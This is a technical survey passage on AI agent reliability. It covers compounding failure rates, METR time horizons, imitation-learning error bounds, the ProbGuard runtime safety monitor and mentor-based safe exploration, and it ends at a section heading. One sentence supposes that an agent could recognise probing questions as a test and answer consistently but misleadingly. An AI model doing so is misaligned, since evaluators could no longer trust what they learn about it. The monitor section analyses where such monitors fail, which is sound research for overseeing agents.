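The original theorem requires a single δ to hold for every goal up to the chosen depth, though its proof uses only a small subset of these goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is not optimal and its action depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1, some deep enough goal violates this condition. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible chance of success on each sub-goal achieves less than 90% of the best chance on a sequence of 11.

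Agents with a single purpose need to know far less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that is optimal for one reward function, in an environment the observer initially knows nothing about. With n states and m actions, the agent's policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits about an environment with 1,900 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the original theorem unnatural, because reinforcement learning usually defines a task by its rewards.

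Even for an agent that qualifies, "containing a world model" means only that the agent's policy encodes the model. Richens and colleagues state that they do not prove the agent uses it for planning. A lookup table with the right first action for every either-or goal would also contain a world model in this sense.

The observer would also have to ask too many questions in a large environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Finding each switch among 50 trials takes about six questions if the observer halves the range each time, or about 12,000 questions in total. An environment with ten million states, the size of the ACAS X problem, has 10¹⁴ pairs of states for each action, so an observer could check only selected transitions.

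### Looking for false beliefs

An observer can use an agent's choices to learn about the world if they know the agent is competent, or about the agent if they know the world. Richens and colleagues emphasise the first use. They hope to extract models from agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do, and to use these models to check the agents' plans. But the observer needs a reason to trust the agent's competence without testing it directly. A direct test would mean letting the agent run the machine, and the observer could then count the breakdowns instead of inferring their frequency from the agent's choices.

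The second use is closer to finding errors before they cause failures. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that running fast breaks the machine only 2% of the time. It switches at k = 1 instead of k = 5, and an observer who knows the true risk is 10% can see the mistake before the agent breaks the machine. The main theorem does not cover this agent, because its false belief makes it fail badly on the goals between the two switching points. Richens and colleagues therefore give a variant that assumes only that the agent performs well according to its own model. The same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound.

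This variant assumes that the agent has a model and plans well with it. An agent that believed the correct 10% but miscalculated the chances could also switch at k = 1. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions on which an agent does badly, because the cause could be bad planning or a wrong model. They prove that an observer who sees only an agent's behaviour can construct a false model in which a failing agent appears competent. An agent that recognised the questions as a test could also give consistent but misleading answers.

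Lu and colleagues propose certifying a transition if the agent's choices are consistent with its true probability, taken from a trusted source such as a simulator. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper. A designer could use this check to decide which parts of an environment an agent may enter, provided the true probabilities there are already known.

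## How the chance of failure grows over a long task

An agent that is right at almost every step can still fail most long tasks, because small chances of failure accumulate. The simplest model of this is a Markov chain with two states, on course and failed. A Markov chain is an MDP with a fixed policy, so only chance determines what happens next. At every step, a run that is still on course moves to the failed state with the same probability p, and the failed state is absorbing. The machine from the first section was such a chain, with p = 0.1, when its operator always ran it fast.

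If an agent has probability p of failing at each step, it completes n steps without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 99.9% reliability per step, the probability of completing a 500-step task without failing is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 500 steps | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
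| 99.9% | 61% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 95% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

The last column is the agent's half-life, named by analogy with radioactive decay. The length completed 80% of the time is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the half-life, or about a third, because an agent that completes one stretch 80% of the time completes three in a row 51% of the time. An error rate ten times lower makes every length ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that progress can therefore look slow on short tests, where 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy are hard to tell apart, while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly.

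### Half-lives in METR's data

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each agent several times on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

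Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether a constant rate of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task could explain these curves. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An exponential curve fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though Ord ran no formal comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

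People did much better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Ord gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so the prediction should be about 0.4% and the gap is wider than Ord supposed.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment for a run that has not failed yet. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which lets this rate change:

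S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the scale. During the task, the hazard rate stays constant if k = 1, falls if k < 1 and rises if k > 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37.

METR's curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon, fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve. The choice of curve makes little difference near a 50% success rate but a large one elsewhere. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

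| Chance of success | Constant rate | METR's curve with β = 1 | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 hours | 360 hours | 296 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |

Much useful work needs 99% reliability, but estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 17. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

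### The newest horizons

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to measure them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks in METR's suite were long enough to test the model. In May 2026, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

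METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new task suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If 40 hours were GPT-6 Astra's half-life, it would have a 1.7% chance of failing per human hour, compared with 51% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trend applies to work that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

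The human times behind these figures are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A constant failure rate per human minute cannot produce this pattern, because an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of thirty-minute ones.

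### Tasks of mixed difficulty

METR's curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a k below 1 even if the hazard rate never changes within any of them. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. A k below 1 is therefore not enough to show that an agent's hazard rate falls as it gets further into a task.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. The agent completes 55% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched this figure would predict 30% for two-hour tasks and 9% for four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 38% and 25%. The agent fails almost all the hard tasks at four hours, so nearly all its successes come from the easy ones, which have a lower failure rate.

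METR's repeated runs suggest that such differences are large, and that a 50% horizon mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of them.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if task difficulty can vary freely but does not depend on length, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with every k of 0.6 or more within the tasks. The hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. The same result holds for METR's curve, with β in place of k.

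Running each task twice can separate these cases. If the runs are independent, both succeed with the probability that a single run would have if the hazard were doubled. When the hazard is constant within tasks, doubling it has the same effect as doubling the length. In the mixture above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 38% of the time, exactly the rate for one run of a two-hour task. In general,

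chance that both runs succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) t),

where k is now the shape within tasks. With k = 2, the match would come at 1.4 hours.

Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard, but some evidence of a rising one. In the older data, this evidence appeared for all five models with horizons above 100 minutes. In the newer data, it appeared for three of the five models that had enough runs from separate batches. The result is fragile, because the evidence disappeared for all ten models with long horizons when Zhao kept only the newer tasks whose lengths METR had measured by timing people.

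### The same steps in a longer task

Both readings of the curve assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on chained arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. The open model Qwen3-8B completed the first 24 steps correctly in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling a 48-step task to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points.

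Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. A failure rate measured on short tasks can therefore be too low for the same steps in a long task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate returned to about the level of a short task. Splitting a task this way only works if something can verify the intermediate result.

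METR's tasks are very different from chained arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a benchmark that records only whether a run finished usually cannot detect the effect, because finishing rates can be the same whether longer tasks are harder throughout or failure becomes more likely towards the end. Zhao suggests that benchmarks also record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

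### Recovery and clustered errors

In the basic chain, every error is final. Suppose an agent makes an error at one step in 1,000 but immediately notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. These repairs raise its chance of completing 500 steps from 61% to 95%. The survival curve is still exponential, with a failure rate ten times lower. Ord took the good exponential fit as a sign that agents recover poorly from mistakes, but an agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors fits an exponential just as well. Recovery changes the shape of the curve only if it becomes easier or harder during the task.

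Clustering changes the chance of failure even when the average error rate stays the same. If an agent averages one error per 1,000 steps and its errors come in bursts of ten, a burst starts on average only once in 10,000 steps. About 95% of its 500-step runs then contain no errors, compared with 61% when errors are independent. But if a task can tolerate up to three errors, clustering raises the chance of failure from 0.2% to 5%.

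Sinha and colleagues found one reason errors cluster in language models. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them look up words each turn and keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. The agent also bases its belief on this record, so an error in it can cause mistakes at every later step. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reason before answering largely did not.

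Self-conditioning does not easily explain Zhao's result, because Zhao counted each run only up to its first wrong step, before the answer contained any errors for the model to repeat.

### Why imitation can do worse

An agent that learns by copying someone can accumulate mistakes faster than a constant error rate would predict. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. In situations like those in the recordings, it chooses a wrong action with probability ε. A wrong action may take the car to the edge of the road, where the human never drove, so the recordings don't include an example of how to get back.

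The cost over T steps follows from adding up what each first mistake can lead to. Say that every step spent driving badly costs 1. The first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε, and in the worst case the car drives badly from then on, for T − t + 1 steps. The expected cost is therefore at most

ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the T²ε bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. With ε = 0.001 and 500 steps, a car that never recovers from its first mistake drives badly for 107 steps on average. If each mistake affected only one step, the average would be 0.5. Doubling the drive to 1,000 steps raises the average for the car that never recovers to 368. The chance of having made a mistake still follows the constant-rate formula, and the extra growth comes from the time spent in unfamiliar states afterwards.

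Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collect the missing examples with a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain and repeat.

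Now ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. We can bound the cost by comparing a run in which the learner controls the first t steps before the demonstrator takes over with one in which it controls the first t + 1. The two runs can differ only if the learner errs at that extra step, which has probability ε. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards, each extra step by the learner adds at most uε, and all T steps together add at most uTε.

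If the demonstrator can always bring the car back within three steps, u is 3 and the bound for the 500-step drive is 1.5. After 15 rounds in a kart-racing game, DAgger produced a policy that no longer fell off the track, while more ordinary demonstrations did not help the plain imitator. But if a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, even the demonstrator cannot undo it, so u is about T and the bound is quadratic again. This is why some agents ask a mentor before acting.

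### When the quadratic term disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation often needs less data than the T²ε bound implies. Their general result covers neural networks trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the demonstrated action.

Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses from a list of N policies that includes the demonstrator's. Consider a policy that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a run with probability q. It agrees with all n recorded runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so a policy with a large q is unlikely to survive the comparison. With 95% confidence, every policy that matches all the recordings has

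q ≤ ln(N/0.05)/n.

With a million policies and 1,000 recordings, q is at most 1.7%, whether the runs have 50 steps or 5,000. If a failed run costs 1 in total, the expected cost is at most 0.017. If each step of a 500-step run can cost 1, the expected cost is at most 500 times the bound on q, or about 8.4. This limit grows linearly with the number of steps, T.

The older bound remains correct for a given ε. But longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from, so the error per step after n recordings shrinks as T grows. This depends on the learner using the same policy at every step. If it learned a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies would grow exponentially with T, and the quadratic growth would return. Foster and colleagues also show that methods such as DAgger cannot in general improve on plain imitation without further assumptions.

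The list must also contain the demonstrator's policy, which is impossible if the demonstrator sees more than the learner. In the tiger problem, a demonstrator who can see the tiger opens the safe door at once and never listens. A learner who can't see the tiger observes the demonstrator opening each door half the time, copies this and gets an expected reward of −45. DAgger does not help, because the demonstrator still advises opening a door in the initial state.

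### Predicting failure during a run

However it was trained, an agent may still need a monitor that can interrupt it before it fails. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) build such a monitor in *PROBGUARD* by learning a Markov chain from an agent's past runs. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

A domain expert first chooses yes-or-no questions, called predicates, about what matters for safety. In this example, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so three predicates give at most eight states. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from each state to every other state. Here, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability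 of 17%.

ProbGuard looks up the running agent's abstract state and calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, using the same recursion as for the machine's risk of breaking. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes, either by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to a language model's prompt and letting the model choose its action again.

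Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on seven driving scenarios in the Apollo simulator, whose driving software is not a language model. The monitor gave some warning before every violation.

| Threshold θ | False alarm rate on safe drives | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.2 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| 0.5 | 75% | 9.3 seconds | 23.0 seconds |
| 0.7 | 100% | 15.8 seconds | 38.7 seconds |

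The warning times in the abstract, 15.84 seconds without false alarms and 38.66 seconds at a stricter threshold, are the longest ones. At θ = 0.3, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the failure, too late for most corrections. At θ = 0.7, the monitor also sounded an alarm on every safe drive, so an alarm did not show whether a drive would fail.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without a monitor it behaved unsafely in 41% of runs.

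| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe runs per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0.68 |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.60 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.52 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 0.26 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 0.25 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.29 |

Warning the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original completion rate. The ratio in the last column tests whether the monitor picks out the right runs, because stopping runs at random would reduce both rates in proportion and leave the ratio at 0.68. At θ = 0.3, the monitor does only slightly better than random stopping. Warning the agent at θ = 0.9 does far better, and loses much less completed work than stopping runs at the same threshold.

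### How far to trust the predicted risk

The learned chain assumes that the abstract state contains everything relevant about the past. This is false in the kitchen example, because a robot that has just left and one that has been away for nine minutes have the same three answers. Suppose that in 100 recorded absences with the stove on, the robot returned after one minute 80 times and stayed away until the limit 20 times. The learned chain gives a 20% risk of a violation for as long as the robot is away, so with θ = 0.7 the monitor would never intervene. The true risk is 20% when the robot leaves and rises to 100% once it has been gone for more than a minute.

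Adding the minutes away to the state would fix this, much as Bellman added counts to the state of the machine. Wang and colleagues include a countdown for traffic rules with deadlines. But every addition multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer recorded moves for estimating each probability. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as the main threat to their results.

Another difficulty is that some valid moves never occur in the recordings. To avoid treating them as impossible, ProbGuard can add 1 to the count of every move the expert considers valid, a method called Laplace smoothing. If a state has four valid successors and appears 30 times without leading to the unsafe one, smoothing gives the unsafe move a probability of 1/34, or 2.9%. An agent that passes through the state 20 times then has a predicted risk of 45%, even though the unsafe move was never recorded. In the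 driving chains, where the state rarely changes from one moment to the next, smoothing required so many samples that Wang and colleagues went back to plain counts, which set the probability of every unseen move to zero.

Their guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. For a plain count of how many runs end badly, the standard formula requires

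n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²), or 185 runs.

Wang and colleagues report that plain counts require 185 to 1,016 runs, and that a stronger guarantee with smoothing requires 530 to about 100,000 in the household tasks. They learned each chain from only 30 runs, for which the simple formula guarantees an error of at most 0.25. That is larger than the gap between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. The guarantee also does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of predicates.

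A short record without failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent fails in a proportion p of runs, it completes n independent runs without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. So n runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30 such runs, the rate could still be as high as about 10%, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

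Counting steps instead of runs leads to the same limit. Thirty clean runs of 500 steps contain 15,000 clean steps, which would put the failure rate per step below 0.0002 if the rate were constant and the steps independent. The chance of failure could then still be as high as about 10% over 500 steps and 63% over 5,000 steps. It could be higher than 63% if steps are harder in longer tasks.

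## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking for help

An evaluator can count an agent's failures only if the agent can start a new run after each one. Most learning programs also need to be able to start again, because they learn what an action does by trying it. If a single try can do permanent damage, the agent learns of the danger too late to avoid it.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, an absorbing state with a reward of 1 at every step, and the other to Hell, an absorbing state with a reward of 0. The agent does not know which is which. This is similar to choosing between the tiger's two doors without the option of listening, and the agent's one choice determines all later rewards.

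Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability q. If that action leads to Heaven, the expected regret over T steps is (1 − q)(T − 1). In the mirror-image world, where it leads to Hell, the expected regret is q(T − 1). The two add up to T − 1, so in at least one world the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, or about half a point per step however long the run lasts. A learner has a useful guarantee if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. No learner can guarantee that here, whatever its algorithm or computing power, because the two worlds look identical until the agent has chosen.

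Avoiding the risk does not help either. If the agent knows a third action that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, it can avoid Hell by always taking that action, but it still gets 0.5 less per step than it would in Heaven.

### How ordinary guarantees avoid the problem

Many regret guarantees assume resets. If the agent returns to the start every 100 steps, it loses 99 points by choosing Hell once, or about 0.0001 points per step when averaged over a million steps. Other guarantees assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, as do Bellman's 1957 proof and the theorem by Richens and colleagues. Under that assumption, the agent can leave Hell and make up for any mistake later.

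A less obvious approach is to compare the agent, at each step, with the best policy from its current position. An agent in Hell then counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain to approach the best value still available to them in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since it might otherwise miss something better. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any given event either happens eventually or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it cannot destroy itself.

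Simple random exploration has the same effect. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. If an agent beside a trap picks at random between two actions on 1% of its steps, and one of the actions is fatal, it has a 0.5% chance per step of taking the fatal one. After 1,000 steps beside the trap, the probability that it has fallen in is 99.3%.

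### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor, who need not be optimal. The environment is an MDP without resets. It may have infinitely many states, each described by n numbers that the agent can see. At any step the agent may ask for help, and the mentor then shows what they would do in that state. The agent learns only from these answers and never observes a reward. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both start from the same state and run separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1, which includes all the reward lost because of the early mistake.

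In Heaven or Hell, one question is enough. In a world where the same state never recurs, the agent has to judge which earlier answers still apply. The paper's assumption about this is local generalisation:

‖P(s, πᵐ(s)) − P(s, πᵐ(s′))‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

Here πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state after action a. The left side is the largest change in any outcome's probability if the agent, in state s, uses the mentor's action from a similar state s′ instead of the mentor's action for s. This change is at most L times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If L were 0.2 per millimetre, treating one spot as the mentor treated the other would change the probability of any outcome by at most two percentage points.

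The agent runs a learning program that predicts the mentor's action in the current state. It then checks its record for a state within distance ε where the mentor took that same action. If there is one, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and adds the answer to the record. It also occasionally asks at random to train the program.

The proof has three steps, each of which reduces a harder problem to an easier one:

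1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Suppose there are two actions and the mentor follows one of 1,000 known policies. A program that hears the right answer after every guess, and always sides with the majority of the policies not yet ruled out, makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. If it hears the answer on a random 1% of steps, the limit on expected mistakes rises a hundredfold, to 900.
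2. **From mistakes to catastrophes.** When the agent acts on a wrong guess, the mentor has still taken that action within distance ε, so the added risk is at most Lε. The total added risk is at most Lε times the number of wrong guesses.
3. **From catastrophes to reward.** A departure from the mentor's path can cost at most 1 per step for the rest of the run. The regret is therefore at most about T times the total added risk.

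A smaller ε makes each wrong guess safer but leads to more questions, since the agent needs examples throughout the n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues balance the two by setting ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and asking about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions. There are then roughly T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong guesses, and the total added risk is about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by T gives the theorem:

regret ≤ C L d T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) log T

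C is a constant, and d measures how complicated the mentor's policy might be. For a list of N policies that choose between two actions, d is at most log₂ N. The number of questions grows with the same power of T. A second version of the theorem covers broader classes of policies if the next state is never too predictable.

This agent avoids a constant risk per step by being more careful when it expects a longer run. With n = 1, it uses ε = 0.01 and asks about 1,000 random questions over 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, it uses ε = 0.001 and asks about 32,000.

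### What the rate amounts to

With one dimension, the exponent is 3/4, so the regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/4). With ten, the exponent is 21/22, so the regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/22). The table sets C, L and d to 1.

| Steps | n = 1, without the logarithm | n = 10, without the logarithm | n = 1, full bound | n = 10, full bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.032 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 7.4 |
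| 10⁹ | 0.006 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 8.1 |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 7.9 |

*Bound on regret per step.*

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 1 per step, which makes every figure in the last column vacuous. With ten dimensions, the full bound drops below 1 only for runs longer than about 10⁴⁴ steps. An agent taking a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than 10²⁷.

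The limit on questions is no better. At n = 10 and a million steps, the T^(21/22) term alone allows the agent to ask on 53% of steps. The limit also contains the diameter of the visited region raised to the power n, so doubling the diameter multiplies that term by 1,024.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the dimension n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for processes where every error is recoverable. Irreversible mistakes therefore do not worsen the exponent, which comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with examples. Demonstrations recorded before the run could replace many of the questions.

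The theorem matters because it shows that safe learning is possible at all under these conditions, and weaker conditions would not be enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that a mentor and local generalisation are not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In the worst case, the agent must then either ask for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They also show that a simple policy class is not enough without local generalisation.

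### Other ways to supply the missing knowledge

Constrained MDPs limit safety costs separately from reward, as Geibel and Wysotzki do with risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell examined two results in which an agent learns an unknown constraint without ever violating it. Both assume that the agent already knows one policy that satisfies the constraint by a margin, that it observes the safety costs, and that it periodically returns to the start. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that knew a safe policy would already know which choice leads to Heaven.

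Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The agent takes an action itself only if every hypothesis it has not ruled out gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. The action is then probably safe, because the advisor never enters a trap and the agent has probably not ruled out the true hypothesis. If the advisor also has some minimum chance of choosing an optimal action in every state, the agent's regret against the *optimal* policy goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, so the agent can outperform its advisor. The regret bound is weak for short runs, however. With ten hypotheses, five actions and an advisor who acts optimally at least 10% of the time, it becomes informative only when the average run exceeds about 35 million steps, even with its other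 factors set to 1.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner request trial runs of a policy it specifies. This requires something, such as an accurate simulator, that can run the policy without harming the learner. The regret grows like √T and the number of simulated steps only like log T. But the bound contains a factor for how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that in the worst case this factor makes both grow linearly in T.

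*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent assigns probabilities to possible worlds and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the highest value in the worst of these worlds. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

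To see why this prevents new kinds of disaster, take any event E that has never happened, and imagine a world exactly like the real one except that all rewards stop once E occurs. No evidence can count against this world more than against the real one until E happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this world in its set, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

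(1 − β) / (c w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the prior probability of the imagined world divided by w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, limiting the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be no more than 10⁻¹¹. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, but the agent avoids harmless or beneficial novelties in the same way.

| Approach | What the agent must have in advance | Help while learning |
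|---|---|---|
| Constrained MDPs with unknown constraints | A policy that is safe with room to spare | Resets and observed safety costs |
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | An advisor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Maillard and colleagues | A finite set of states | Trial runs of chosen policies |
| Cohen and Hutter | Classes of worlds and mentor policies that include the true ones | A mentor |
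| Plaut and colleagues | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a distance between states | A mentor |

### Mentors and distances in practice

The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor ruins 2% of runs, the agent may too. But the mentor needs only to act safely, which is easier than supervising the agent. Cohen and Hutter observe that a person watching an agent may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves.

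The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. Plaut concedes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that people may respond too slowly and that agents need something safe to do while they wait. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor and let the agent abstain for a reward of 0. The agent acts only in states close enough to familiar ones that an error cannot lose too much reward, and it gradually learns where acting is better than abstaining. This works if abstaining is always safe, which it is not for an aircraft on a collision course.

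Language-model agents can abstain by quitting a task. Plaut describes an experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues told twelve models when to quit across 144 simulated tasks. Safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the gain.

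The assumption about distances is harder to defend. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs the exact distance to the nearest recorded state. If it measured states as ten times closer than they are, the limit on the added risk of each wrong guess would be ten times higher. Plaut reports a test by Czempin and colleagues in the video game CoinRun, where an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations were no better than asking at random for deciding when to call an expert. One of the two best methods had a fixed chance of asking at every step, which makes a call more likely the longer the agent goes without finishing. This works only because running to the wrong place is harmless in this game.

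Smooth distances also work poorly for near misses, because a car that passes within inches of another is in almost the same state as one that crashes. Plaut lists learning from such close calls as an open problem.

### When the state is hidden

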